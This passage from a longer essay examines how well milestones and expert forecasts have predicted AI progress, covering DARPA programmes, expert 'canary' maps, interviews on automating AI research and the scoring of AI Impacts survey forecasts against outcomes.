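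Stanley had much of the ability DARPA wanted in its 1983 plan, but 12 years after the plan's timelines ended. It drove over four times the distance in the plan, at an average of about 31 km/h. However, DARPA gave every vehicle a detailed list of points along the route, and the route had no pedestrians or ordinary traffic. The Urban Challenge of November 2007 added traffic and junctions on a closed military base, and six vehicles finished.

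Google began its self-driving project in 2009 with engineers from the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. Waymo, the company that grew out of it, began charging passengers near Phoenix in December 2018, mostly with a safety driver on board. It opened a fully driverless service to the public there in October 2020, 15 years after Stanley's win, 13 after the Urban Challenge and almost 33 after Martin Marietta's last demonstration. Congress's target for 2015 was not met.

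The same arithmetic helps explain the wait. A vehicle that fails on average every 190 miles has an even chance of finishing the race. American drivers have roughly one police-recorded crash every half a million miles. The comparison is loose, because getting stuck in the desert is not the same as crashing, but it suggests that a taxi company needed reliability to improve by a factor of thousands, whereas winning the race had taken perhaps a factor of ten. The race showed that the approach worked and led Google to invest, but it gave little indication of how long the remaining improvement would take.

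### Translation on the honour system

GALE (Global Autonomous Language Exploitation) began in 2005. It aimed to translate Arabic and Chinese speech and text into English almost instantly, with 90 to 95% accuracy by 2010. DARPA hired teams led by IBM, BBN and the research institute SRI, and each year it could drop the weakest team or end the programme.

Olive, the programme manager, put initial accuracy at 55% for text and 35% for speech. The first-year targets were 75% and 65%. To score a translation, human editors changed it until it had the right meaning, and DARPA subtracted the number of edits per word, as a percentage, from 100%. In one example, a report of a killing in the Iraqi city of Baquba was translated as a killing in "the city of penalty". The sentence needed 11 edits in 33 words, so it scored 67%. All edits had equal weight, so correcting the city's name counted the same as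 changing "the" to "your".

Bergstein (2006) reported for the Associated Press that in the first test, in June 2006, BBN scored 75.3% on Arabic text and 75.2% on Chinese text. On speech it scored 69.4% for Arabic and 67.1% for Chinese. DARPA relied on the honour system, sending the teams the recordings and documents and letting them return their results. Nothing suggests that anyone cheated, but BBN passed the text tests by only two or three edits in every thousand words, so a little human help or slightly more lenient editors could have decided the outcome.

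DARPA took three months to rule on the results and dropped none of the three teams, which had all begun the second year's work by then. From the second year, it tightened the rules so that teams had to reach the required accuracy on a high proportion of documents, because a system could average 75% by scoring 95% on half the documents and 55% on the rest. The third-year targets included 80% accuracy on 80% of the Mandarin speech, and BBN had met its goals for the first two years, according to Speech Technology. In 2011 DARPA began another programme, BOLT, for chat, text messages and informal conversation.

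GALE's accuracy levels were poor markers of when machine translation would become useful, because it was already useful. In May 2005 staff at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, were using earlier DARPA-funded software to sift 5,000 Arabic documents a week, and sent only 300 (6%) for human translation. Google opened a free Arabic–English translation service in April 2006, two months before GALE's first test. A translation that is half wrong can show whether a document is worth reading, but planning a raid requires a more accurate one. The accuracy people need depends on the job, so a single threshold will be too high for some jobs and too low for others.

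### Shared tests

The dispute over Harpy led DARPA to change its methods. When it returned to speech recognition in 1984, its managers and researchers agreed on the tests beforehand. DARPA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then ran annual evaluations in which all teams worked on the same material. As the teams improved, the organisers moved to harder tasks. The chart in *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* runs from sentences read aloud with a 1,000-word vocabulary, through 5,000 and 20,000 words, to news broadcasts and telephone conversations.

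The 1976 results were hard to compare because each team chose its own grammar. Shared tests let every laboratory see whose method worked best and copy it. The National Research Council credits the evaluations with spreading successful techniques quickly and getting them into products. Laboratories without DARPA contracts also took part, including AT&T and Cambridge University. Forecasters can also extend the trend in a series of comparable scores, but the 2004 race produced no such series.

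The main objection is that researchers stop trying ideas that would lower next year's score, even if those ideas might eventually do better. This is a form of Goodhart's law that requires no dishonesty. Dragon, for example, was more accurate than its predecessor but so much slower that it could have done badly in a yearly test that limited computing. The National Research Council acknowledges that the evaluations may have narrowed the range of approaches. Something similar happened in translation, where researchers used BLEU, an automatic score based on how many short runs of words a translation shares with human translations. Olive complained that BLEU did not reflect whether readers could understand the result and that it favoured statistical systems.

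Good scores can also mislead funders. Nelson Morgan, a speech researcher at Berkeley, recalled in Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* that by the late 1990s people commonly described speech recognition as "solved", and DARPA's funding fell. Systems still got 25 to 30% of the words wrong in telephone conversations, about ten times the error rate on easier tasks. In about 2002 DARPA set out to cut this fivefold in five years, to between 5 and 6%. Shared tests made progress easy to measure, but its timing remained hard to predict. Microsoft reported 5.9% on a standard set of telephone conversations in 2016, about nine years after DARPA's deadline.

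The speech evaluations look like the best of DARPA's milestones for forecasting, provided that someone keeps replacing the tasks and someone other than the contestants runs the test. NIST also ran independent tests for later DARPA programmes. *Lessons Learned in Evaluating DARPA Advanced Military Technologies* (Schlenoff, Weiss and Steves, 2010) describes six years of independently evaluating two of them, including one on two-way speech translation for soldiers. GALE's first test would have been more convincing with an independent evaluator.

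### Programmes that left few records

These four cases are famous, which makes them unrepresentative. Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85% of what DARPA attempts fails. If that is right, and if a success is four times as likely as a failure to leave a history that outsiders can use, successes would make up about 41% of the histories but only 15% of the programmes.

The historians' difficulties with their own book show how records go missing. DARPA commissioned the book, but a new head of the office funding it decided to cancel the contract, reasoning that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would be used by the agency's enemies. The historians never got full access to the files, and found more and better documents in the garages, attics and basements of former staff. Strategic Computing never officially ended. When it became clear that the programme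 would not produce machine intelligence, managers redirected its work towards high-performance computing, and Congress never asked for an accounting.

DARPA's culture may add to the problem, though it is healthy in other ways. The agency's director, Stephen Winchell, told Aerospace America that he encourages staff to end their own programmes once an idea can go no further, and that "failure is really not the right word". This saves money, but outsiders may never learn which test an abandoned idea failed.

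The land vehicle shows that a team can pass every yearly test without getting much closer to the final goal, and the Grand Challenges show that a field can fail completely and succeed 19 months later. These few cases are enough to disprove a general rule, but not to establish how often either outcome happens or the typical wait between milestone and product. That wait was 21 years for Harpy and 15 for Stanley, while useful machine translation came before GALE's first test.

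Measuring those rates would require a list of every programme DARPA started in a given period, with the tests and dates its managers set in advance and the result of each go/no-go decision. DARPA is well placed to compile this list, and even an anonymous version would be more useful to AI forecasters than another history of a well-known success. The list would still mostly cover single abilities, such as recognising speech or driving. Strategic Computing was unusual in trying to list what machine intelligence as a whole would need, and AI researchers have since drawn up longer lists.

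## Expert maps of what AI must achieve first

In 2009, 13 researchers whose main interest was human-level AI met to draw a roadmap to it. They agreed on little, because most argued for a route that suited their own work. They produced instead a chart of seven tests, arranged by theories of how children develop and ranging from learning video games to doing ordinary paid jobs. The organisers later compared human-level AI to a mountain with many paths up, where nobody can tell which path is easiest until they reach the top.

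Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, judged that progress in games and language had already put more than half of the chart in question. They were right to warn against treating that figure as a measure of progress toward human-level AI, because the space a test takes up on a chart is a poor guide to its difficulty. They proposed a new map, a network with arrows from each advance to the ones it would bring about.

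### How to find a canary

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) set out a method for drawing such a network and identifying the milestones most worth watching. They call these milestones "canaries", after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

The organisers first choose an event, such as AI that can manipulate elections, then find people who know about different parts of it and ask each only about their own area. A machine learning researcher may have no special insight into the route to human-level AI but can say where today's methods fail, and a psychologist can say what people do that machines can't. Overcoming each shortcoming becomes a milestone. For example, if campaign managers report that voters stop replying once they realise they are chatting with a bot, more natural conversation becomes a milestone.

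Next, the experts draw arrows between the milestones. At a minimum, an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. The organisers can choose a stricter meaning, that B is impossible without A. The experts discuss their disagreements and vote on any that remain.

Finally, they look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks that must be passed to reach something important. Either kind can be a canary. In the house example, the foundations would count as both.

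Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They used interviews held with 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020. Fourteen of the experts worked in machine learning or computer science, and the others came from fields such as psychology, philosophy and neuroscience. Cremer and Whittlestone drew 34 milestones from the answers, ranging from grammar to conscious perception.

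Cremer and Whittlestone then drew the arrows between milestones themselves, without the experts. The trial therefore tested the collection of milestones but not the method's more original part, the group discussion of how they depend on one another. They identified three canaries, or early warning signs, from the resulting map, which they call "far from definitive".

| Canary | What the AI system can do | What they expected it to help unlock |
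|---|---|---|
| Representations that allow variable binding | Break what it observes into separate, abstract parts and attach symbols to them | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, forming concepts, flexible memory |
| Flexible memory | Store knowledge, recognise when it applies and reuse it | Learning continuously, learning from changing data, revising old interpretations |
| Positing unobservables | Use concepts that nobody can see in a scene, such as number or intention | Reasoning about causes |

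They explained the arrows around flexible memory. For example, a system whose actions are rewarded only after a long delay has to remember what it did. Flexible memory in turn requires compact, abstract representations, because raw images and sounds take up too much room to store.

The choice of canaries seems fragile. Cremer and Whittlestone's 2020 workshop paper, *Canaries in Technology Mines*, used the same interviews but named only two canaries, leaving out unobservables. The variable-binding canary also merges three milestones that the experts had named separately and combines their arrows. Splitting grammar into several skills would likewise give more arrows to any milestone that leads to it. The arrow counts therefore depend partly on how finely someone divides the milestones.

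### The case against asking for years

Cremer and Whittlestone offered their method as an alternative to surveys that ask experts to predict a year. They object that the questions are often ambiguous, the surveys define expertise narrowly, and the respondents have no training in forecasting. A more interesting objection is that surveys don't show why experts disagree or what would change their minds. If one expert answers 2030 and another 2090, a government learns little about what to watch for in the meantime. They also criticize projects that track AI progress for following many measures without working out which ones matter.

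This argument gives good reason to think that maps can be more useful than dates, but less reason to think that they are more accurate. The judgment that AI can't reach B without A is also a forecast, and the people making it would have no training in forecasting. The map also doesn't include times. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that very rapid progress could follow some canaries, and suggest that later maps include estimates of the gaps.

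They acknowledge other weaknesses. A poorly understood milestone may turn out to be several, and a newly discovered arrow could create a new canary. Maps of broader events will be less reliable. A wrong map could misdirect attention. Even a good map might speed up AI by showing researchers what to work on, much as the red cells did for chip makers. They still prefer an imperfect map to the private guesses that officials would otherwise use. They would also rather monitor some false alarms than miss a real one, so they favour a low bar for calling something a canary, although too low a bar would leave planners watching everything.

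### Variable binding, grammar and mathematics

Variable binding means keeping track of what belongs to what. Someone who hears that Anna has the red cup and Ben has the blue one binds "red" to Anna's cup, and someone told that *x* is 7 binds 7 to *x*. Cremer and Whittlestone expected both grammar and mathematical reasoning to depend on representations that allow variable binding. Language models now write grammatical prose with ease and prove new theorems. These abilities can be interpreted in three ways.

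The models may have bypassed the prerequisite, producing sentences and proofs from statistical patterns without binding anything, or they may have met it in a form the experts did not expect. The milestone may also be too vague to determine which happened.

The interviewees had already disagreed about this in 2019. Pessimists thought deep learning, the method behind today's AI, lacked some insight needed for grammar and disentangled representations. Optimists thought deep learning would acquire such abilities or that intelligence didn't need them.

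The clearest evidence that a neural network can learn variable binding comes from a small experiment. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 17-line programs. A program might contain the lines "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q" among many irrelevant ones, and the model had to give the value of z. It had to follow the chain from z to q to b to find the answer, 8, and some chains had four steps.

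At first the model guessed and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned the shortcut of answering with a number from the first or second line, and its accuracy rose to 56%. Later it learned to follow the chains and answered more than 99.9% of unseen programs correctly.

To check how the model did this, Wu and colleagues replaced parts of its internal activity with the values those parts would have held if the original number had been different. When the answer changed to match, they knew those parts carried the number. This let them trace the number from line to line along the chain. They also found separate groups of internal values for numbers and for variable names. Swapping only those groups changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names.

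Nobody had built a binding mechanism into the network, so this finding supports the view that models can meet the prerequisite in an unexpected form. But the model also kept its shortcut, a partial bypass of the supposed prerequisite, and still used it when the answer was on the first line. The shortcut alone would have met a milestone worded as "answers most of these questions correctly".

The evidence from full-size language models is less direct. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that language models often bind things by their order. In its example, a prompt says that box A contains an apple, box B a banana and box C cherries. When asked about box B, a model uses the fact that it came second to retrieve the second fruit. This is real binding, but tracking order falls short of the general-purpose symbols that the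 experts seem to have had in mind.

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) reports a "binding subspace" in Qwen2.5-7B, a publicly available language model. The researchers generated 1,000 random programs and found that the model's internal states for each letter formed a tight cluster, whatever the surrounding code. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they had first selected the 30 dimensions that best predicted the letter, so some separation was to be expected. Identifying the letter *x* is also easier than identifying the value *x* holds.

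Language models probably bind variables, in ways they learned for themselves. That doesn't show that grammar or mathematics depends on binding, because larger models trained on more data might have gained all three abilities separately. A better test would be to disable the binding mechanism in a large model and see whether its grammar and proofs fail while its other abilities survive. Researchers could also examine saved copies of a model from different stages of training to see which ability appeared first.

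The complaint about vagueness is justified too. Cremer and Whittlestone define variable binding as the ability to attach symbols to learned representations so that a system can generalise and reuse them, but they give no test or pass mark. Their looser kind of arrow is also hard to disprove. If an arrow from A to B means only that progress on A makes progress on B more likely, achieving B without A wouldn't prove it wrong, though it would disprove a claim that B is impossible without A.

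The canary failed as an early warning under every interpretation. Language models were writing fluent English by 2020, before the journal article appeared, but the studies of binding inside language models that Wu and colleagues cite date from 2023 and 2024. Researchers therefore found signs of the canary only after one of the abilities it was supposed to precede had arrived. A milestone inside a network is of little use to planners unless someone can detect it when it occurs.

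The other two canaries are just as hard to score. AI agents can save notes to a file and consult them later, which helps them finish long tasks. This could count as flexible memory, or as a way around it, since the underlying model has learned nothing. The definition of positing unobservables refers to concepts missing from "the visual features of a scene". That suits a system that learns from images, but it is harder to apply to a language model, which reads words such as "seven" and "wants" directly.

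### What AI researchers say they would watch for

More recent interviews produced milestones that are easier to observe. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 about the automation of AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so in the past, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

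The researchers disagreed about whether the path was already fairly clear or large obstacles remained. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvement. Academics were more divided. Several thought that major conceptual breakthroughs were still needed, but one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work. Former company researchers were also divided, while most of those in other industry jobs and nonprofits expected major obstacles.

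Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

In 22 of the interviews, participants discussed milestones or evidence that would considerably change their view. They mentioned coding ability most often, in eight cases. Five wanted an existence proof, a single demonstration that AI can do something, even if not yet reliably. Most of the participants' suggestions could mislead in some way.

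| Proposed milestone | What it would suggest | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 10,000 lines of correct code, enough to recreate most of PyTorch, a standard tool for building AI | It can carry out large projects | PyTorch is public, so the AI may have seen the code in training |
| AI completes tasks that take a person 40 hours | It can work alone for long periods | The tasks may be tidier than real research |
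| AI trains a 7-billion-parameter model with very little help | It can run a whole research project | One success may depend on careful instructions from people |
| AI invents a training method that works on a large model | It can contribute new ideas | Outsiders may not know how much people contributed |
| AI makes researchers ten times as productive | It is already speeding up research | Only the company may have the figures |

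One company researcher turned the 40-hour milestone into a date forecast. The researcher assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months and that about five more doublings were needed. This put the milestone about 20 months away, in roughly spring 2027.

Some participants were specific about what would change their minds. A sceptic at a large technology company would "maybe" agree that an intelligence explosion was getting closer if models improved at judging research ideas in fields they had not trained on. A PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that transform a field, but expected AI to find much more efficient training methods within a year or two. An optimist could expect this too. If it happens, neither will have much reason to change their mind, because they disagree about a later milestone.

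Seventeen participants described a similar order of events, in which AI first becomes good at programming, then works more independently, and eventually makes discoveries. This order has held up so far, but it was a fairly safe forecast in 2025, when programmers were already using AI assistants every day.

These milestones may also be hard for the public to see. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can speed up AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected public release. A forecaster at a nonprofit suggested treating heavy internal-only use as a warning sign in itself, although outsiders would need a way to learn of it.

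Field and colleagues' milestones are much easier to test than Cremer and Whittlestone's canaries, but they are further from what people care about. Most of them are signs of progress and may not be prerequisites. AI could automate research without ever rewriting PyTorch, for example. The same forecaster pointed out that making a regulatory limit more concrete tends to make it more "decoupled" from the danger it stands for.

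The split between companies and universities is only a rough finding. The sample was not random. Field and colleagues recruited seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", so the sample probably has a larger share of people who take the idea seriously than the field does. They also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort the transcripts into the positions shown in their charts.

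### Beliefs about dependence

Interviews are a good way to collect possible obstacles and find where experts disagree. They are also a way to record in advance what evidence an expert would accept, which makes it harder to change that standard later. But an arrow from A to B on an expert's map shows only that the expert *believes* B depends on A.

Agreement among experts may be weaker evidence than it seems. Participants in Field and colleagues' interviews generally reported that their colleagues thought as they did, so seven people from a few companies don't provide seven independent opinions. Experts can also agree that something is necessary because none of them has thought of a way around it. Chip industry specialists made this mistake about lithography, though they knew their field far better than anyone knows the route to human-level AI.

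Cremer and Whittlestone support their approach by noting that abilities come in sequence in both engineering and cognitive development. That is often true, but machines need not gain abilities in the same order as people. Children can pick up toys long before they can write an essay, whereas language models wrote passable essays before robots could reliably tidy a room.

A better map would attach two probabilities to each arrow from A to B. Experts could estimate the chance that AI will achieve B by 2032 if it achieves A by 2029, and the chance if it doesn't. Answers of 60% and 5% would mean that they consider A close to a prerequisite. Answers of 60% and 50% would mean that A barely changes their estimate, even if they had drawn the arrow. Researchers could score only one of the two estimates per arrow, but a map with several dozen arrows would provide a reasonable test, as long as someone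 had written down beforehand what would count as achieving A and B.

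## Past forecasts of AI milestones and when the milestones arrived

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers to predict when AI will be able to do several dozen specific tasks and when it will reach human level. The group described each task in advance, so anyone can now compare the predicted dates and order with the actual ones.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, which went out in May and June 2016 to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 replied. The 2022 survey drew on the same two conferences. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered six publication venues and offered $50 for each reply. It drew replies from 2,778 researchers, or 15% of those it reached,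 according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

### How far the headline date moved

The surveys define human-level AI as "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate group of respondents forecast when full automation of labour would arrive, meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption.

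| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, treats the 2023 edition as the latest large survey. It highlights that in a single year, the survey's date for high-level machine intelligence moved by 13 years and its date for full automation by 48. In the six years before that, the first date had moved by only one year. Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, also got 2060 from a separate survey in 2019.

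OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which probably explains much of the change. But the same researchers hardly changed their forecasts for individual tasks. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. If respondents had worked out the date of human-level AI from the milestones before it, the forecasts for both should have moved together, unless respondents had also decided that much less work would remain after the milestones, which the survey had no question about.

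The 2023 dates in the two rows are 69 years apart, and this gap is also hard to explain. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation, or come close.

The form of the question matters almost as much. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by certain fixed years. In 2023, respondents put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away when asked the first way and 34 years away when asked the second. Grace and colleagues didn't know which method was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally to get the headline forecast of 2047.

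### Ten milestones that arrived

The table below compares ten forecasts with outcomes. Eight come from the 2016 survey, and their forecast dates are 2016 plus the median predicted wait. The arrival date is the year a publicly known AI system first clearly did the task. If there is a case for two different years, the table uses the later one.

| Milestone | Forecast | Arrived | Evidence | Error in years |
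|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker | −1 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | 2022 | OpenAI's Whisper | −2 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2023 | GPT-4 | −1 |
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021 | OpenAI's Codex | −3 |
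| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020 | Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set | −5 |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2026 | 2022 | ChatGPT | −4 |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | 2026 | A robot made by Honor ran a half-marathon faster than the human record | −2 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on a paper where the top student got 90 | −25 |
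| Win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2030 (specialists) or 2035 (superforecasters) | 2025 | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 35 out of 42 | −5 or −10 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | 2050 | 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis | −24 |

The Olympiad forecasts come from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the last forecast comes from the 2023 survey.

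All ten milestones arrived earlier than the researchers expected. Outside mathematics, they arrived one to five years early, with an average of 2.6, and took between about half and nine-tenths of the expected time. In mathematics, two milestones arrived about 25 years early. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, by contrast, took two to three times as long as its developers expected.

The last row needs a qualification. The survey asked when AI would be able to take a list of long-standing problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one "without more input from humans". In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain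 software for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Because Alpöge contributed, the proof doesn't meet the survey's wording on a strict reading. Even so, a median of 2050 for the strict version now looks far too late.

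Specialists were still divided about this shortly before it happened. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or more, and another quarter at around 30% or less.

### Were the dates too late in general?

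The table exaggerates how early AI milestones have arrived relative to forecasts, because it leaves out those that haven't arrived yet. For example, a task that researchers expected in 2050 can appear in the table only if it arrived decades early.

A fairer test scores every task, whether or not AI has achieved it. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) does this for all 32 tasks in the survey, as of February 2023. Levermore estimated that the surveyed researchers had expected about nine to be feasible by then. Levermore judged that AI had achieved ten, with a plausible range of seven to 15, so the forecast dates were about right on average.

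Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19. If they had expected every wait to be 1.5 times as long, or two-thirds as long, they would have scored 0.26 or 0.27.

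The evidence that researchers predict milestones too late comes mainly from mathematics and from the years since 2023. Twenty of the 32 median forecast dates had passed by mid-2026, and rescoring the full list would show whether the 2023 result has held up.

### Was the order right?

A rank correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the eight tasks in the table from the 2016 survey, the correlation between the forecast order and the actual order is about 0.65. Some of the arrival dates are debatable, but changing them has little effect on the correlation. Dating translation to 2021 instead of 2023, for example, would raise it only to 0.71.

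Most of that agreement comes from the ends of the list. Poker was first in both orders, and the Putnam competition and the running race were the last two in both. The other five tasks had medians within two years of one another, and for these the forecast order was no help at all. (The correlation among them is slightly negative, but five tasks are too few for that to mean much.)

The result also depends heavily on leaving out milestones that have not been reached. In 2016 researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop worker by about 2022. In November 2026 Erdil still thought this could take up to another year. Adding laundry folding to the list, in last place, lowers the correlation from 0.65 to 0.28.

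Levermore scored the forecasts for all 32 tasks. Shuffling the forecasts at random among the tasks worsened the score from 0.19 to 0.31, which suggests that the researchers knew something about which tasks would come first. But this evidence is weaker than the difference in scores implies, because shuffling produces confident forecasts about the wrong tasks, which are easy to beat. A forecaster who knew nothing about individual tasks could have given each one a 28% chance, which corresponds to expecting nine of the 32 to be achieved, and would have scored about 0.22.

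The researchers' advantage over that simple forecast was therefore small, and it shrank two days after publication, when Levermore changed two judgments, one on the computer game StarCraft 2 and one on AI explaining its moves in games. The researchers' score in the edited post is 0.21. But Levermore's method rounds many of their probabilities down, which probably makes their forecasts look slightly worse than they were.

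### Mathematics before laundry

Forecasters' largest errors about the order of milestones were to expect physical chores before advanced mathematics. The 2016 respondents expected AI to fold laundry about 28 years before it matched the best Putnam students, but it matched the students first. In 2023, when language models were already well known, researchers expected a robot to be able to wire a new house by 2040, ten years before AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem. That order was also wrong, since the Riemann hypothesis has now been resolved while electricians still wire houses.

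The roboticist Hans Moravec had already pointed out in the 1980s that it was easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. AI researchers presumably knew this, but they still mostly predicted that AI would take longer to master the tasks people find harder. They may also have underestimated how much it would help that developers can train a model on a vast amount of written mathematics and that a computer can check many of the answers automatically. A robot learning to fold shirts has far less recorded experience to learn from, and each attempt takes time.

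Not all robotics milestones come last. Honor's robot ran faster than any human before a robot could fold laundry at an ordinary worker's speed, although the 2016 respondents had expected the laundry milestone about six years before the running one. Running along a road repeats the same movement many thousands of times, whereas every crumpled shirt is different. Levermore found that by early 2023, AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code but more slowly in playing games and in robotics, so the split was not simply between mental and physical work.

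For safety planning, these mistakes about the order of milestones may matter more than the errors in dates. Someone planning from the 2016 survey would have expected to see household robots for years before AI could do advanced mathematics. Planners who rely on experts' maps of which milestones depend on which could be misled about the order in the same way.

### Superforecasters and specialists

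AI specialists aren't necessarily good at forecasting AI. One way to test this is to compare them with *superforecasters*, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists between June and October 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that had clear answers by mid-2025, on subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

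According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that occurred.

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
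| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Specialists gave these results about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. This advantage is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. The superforecasters may have relied on the general rule that dramatic change is rare. That rule works well for wars and elections, which would explain why they matched the specialists overall.

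In June 2025, the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts and superforecasters. Members spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and together wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers. This makes the panel more useful than the AI Impacts surveys for finding out why people expect a milestone at a certain time.

The extra effort hasn't prevented the same error. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* includes forecasts for a benchmark of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the experts had expected, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one quarter's set. Later scores could be lower because the benchmark's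 problems change over time.

Other forecasters have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for that year was mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI.

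That group's median forecast for human-level machine intelligence was 2030, much earlier than that of the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys. They may have succeeded because people who expect rapid progress understand AI better, or only because one-year forecasts are easier. Scoring both kinds of forecaster on the same questions over the same period would help distinguish between these explanations.

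### A milestone made of four tests

Metaculus, an online platform that combines its users' forecasts, has a question about when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. General ability is hard to test directly, so the question requires a single system to pass four tests, each of which has become less suitable in some way over time.

| Test | What has happened to it |
|---|---|
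| Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell an AI from a person, of the type needed for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | The contest last took place in 2019 |
| Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to | Language models do so well on these that researchers have moved to harder tests |
| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Models now train on much of the internet, so outsiders can't check the second condition |
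| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | AI companies have little reason to try |

According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick counted the first three tests as passed in February 2026, by GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4 respectively, leaving only the Atari game. Strictly, these passes don't count, because a single system has to pass all four tests, but a newer model could presumably pass the first three.

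*Montezuma's Revenge* was surprisingly the last of the four tests to remain, and this seems to be partly because the game became less popular as a benchmark. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four, because it is the only one with an opponent trying to make the AI fail. Agent57 had beaten the human benchmark at *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2020, although it needed far more than 100 hours of play and couldn't hold a conversation.

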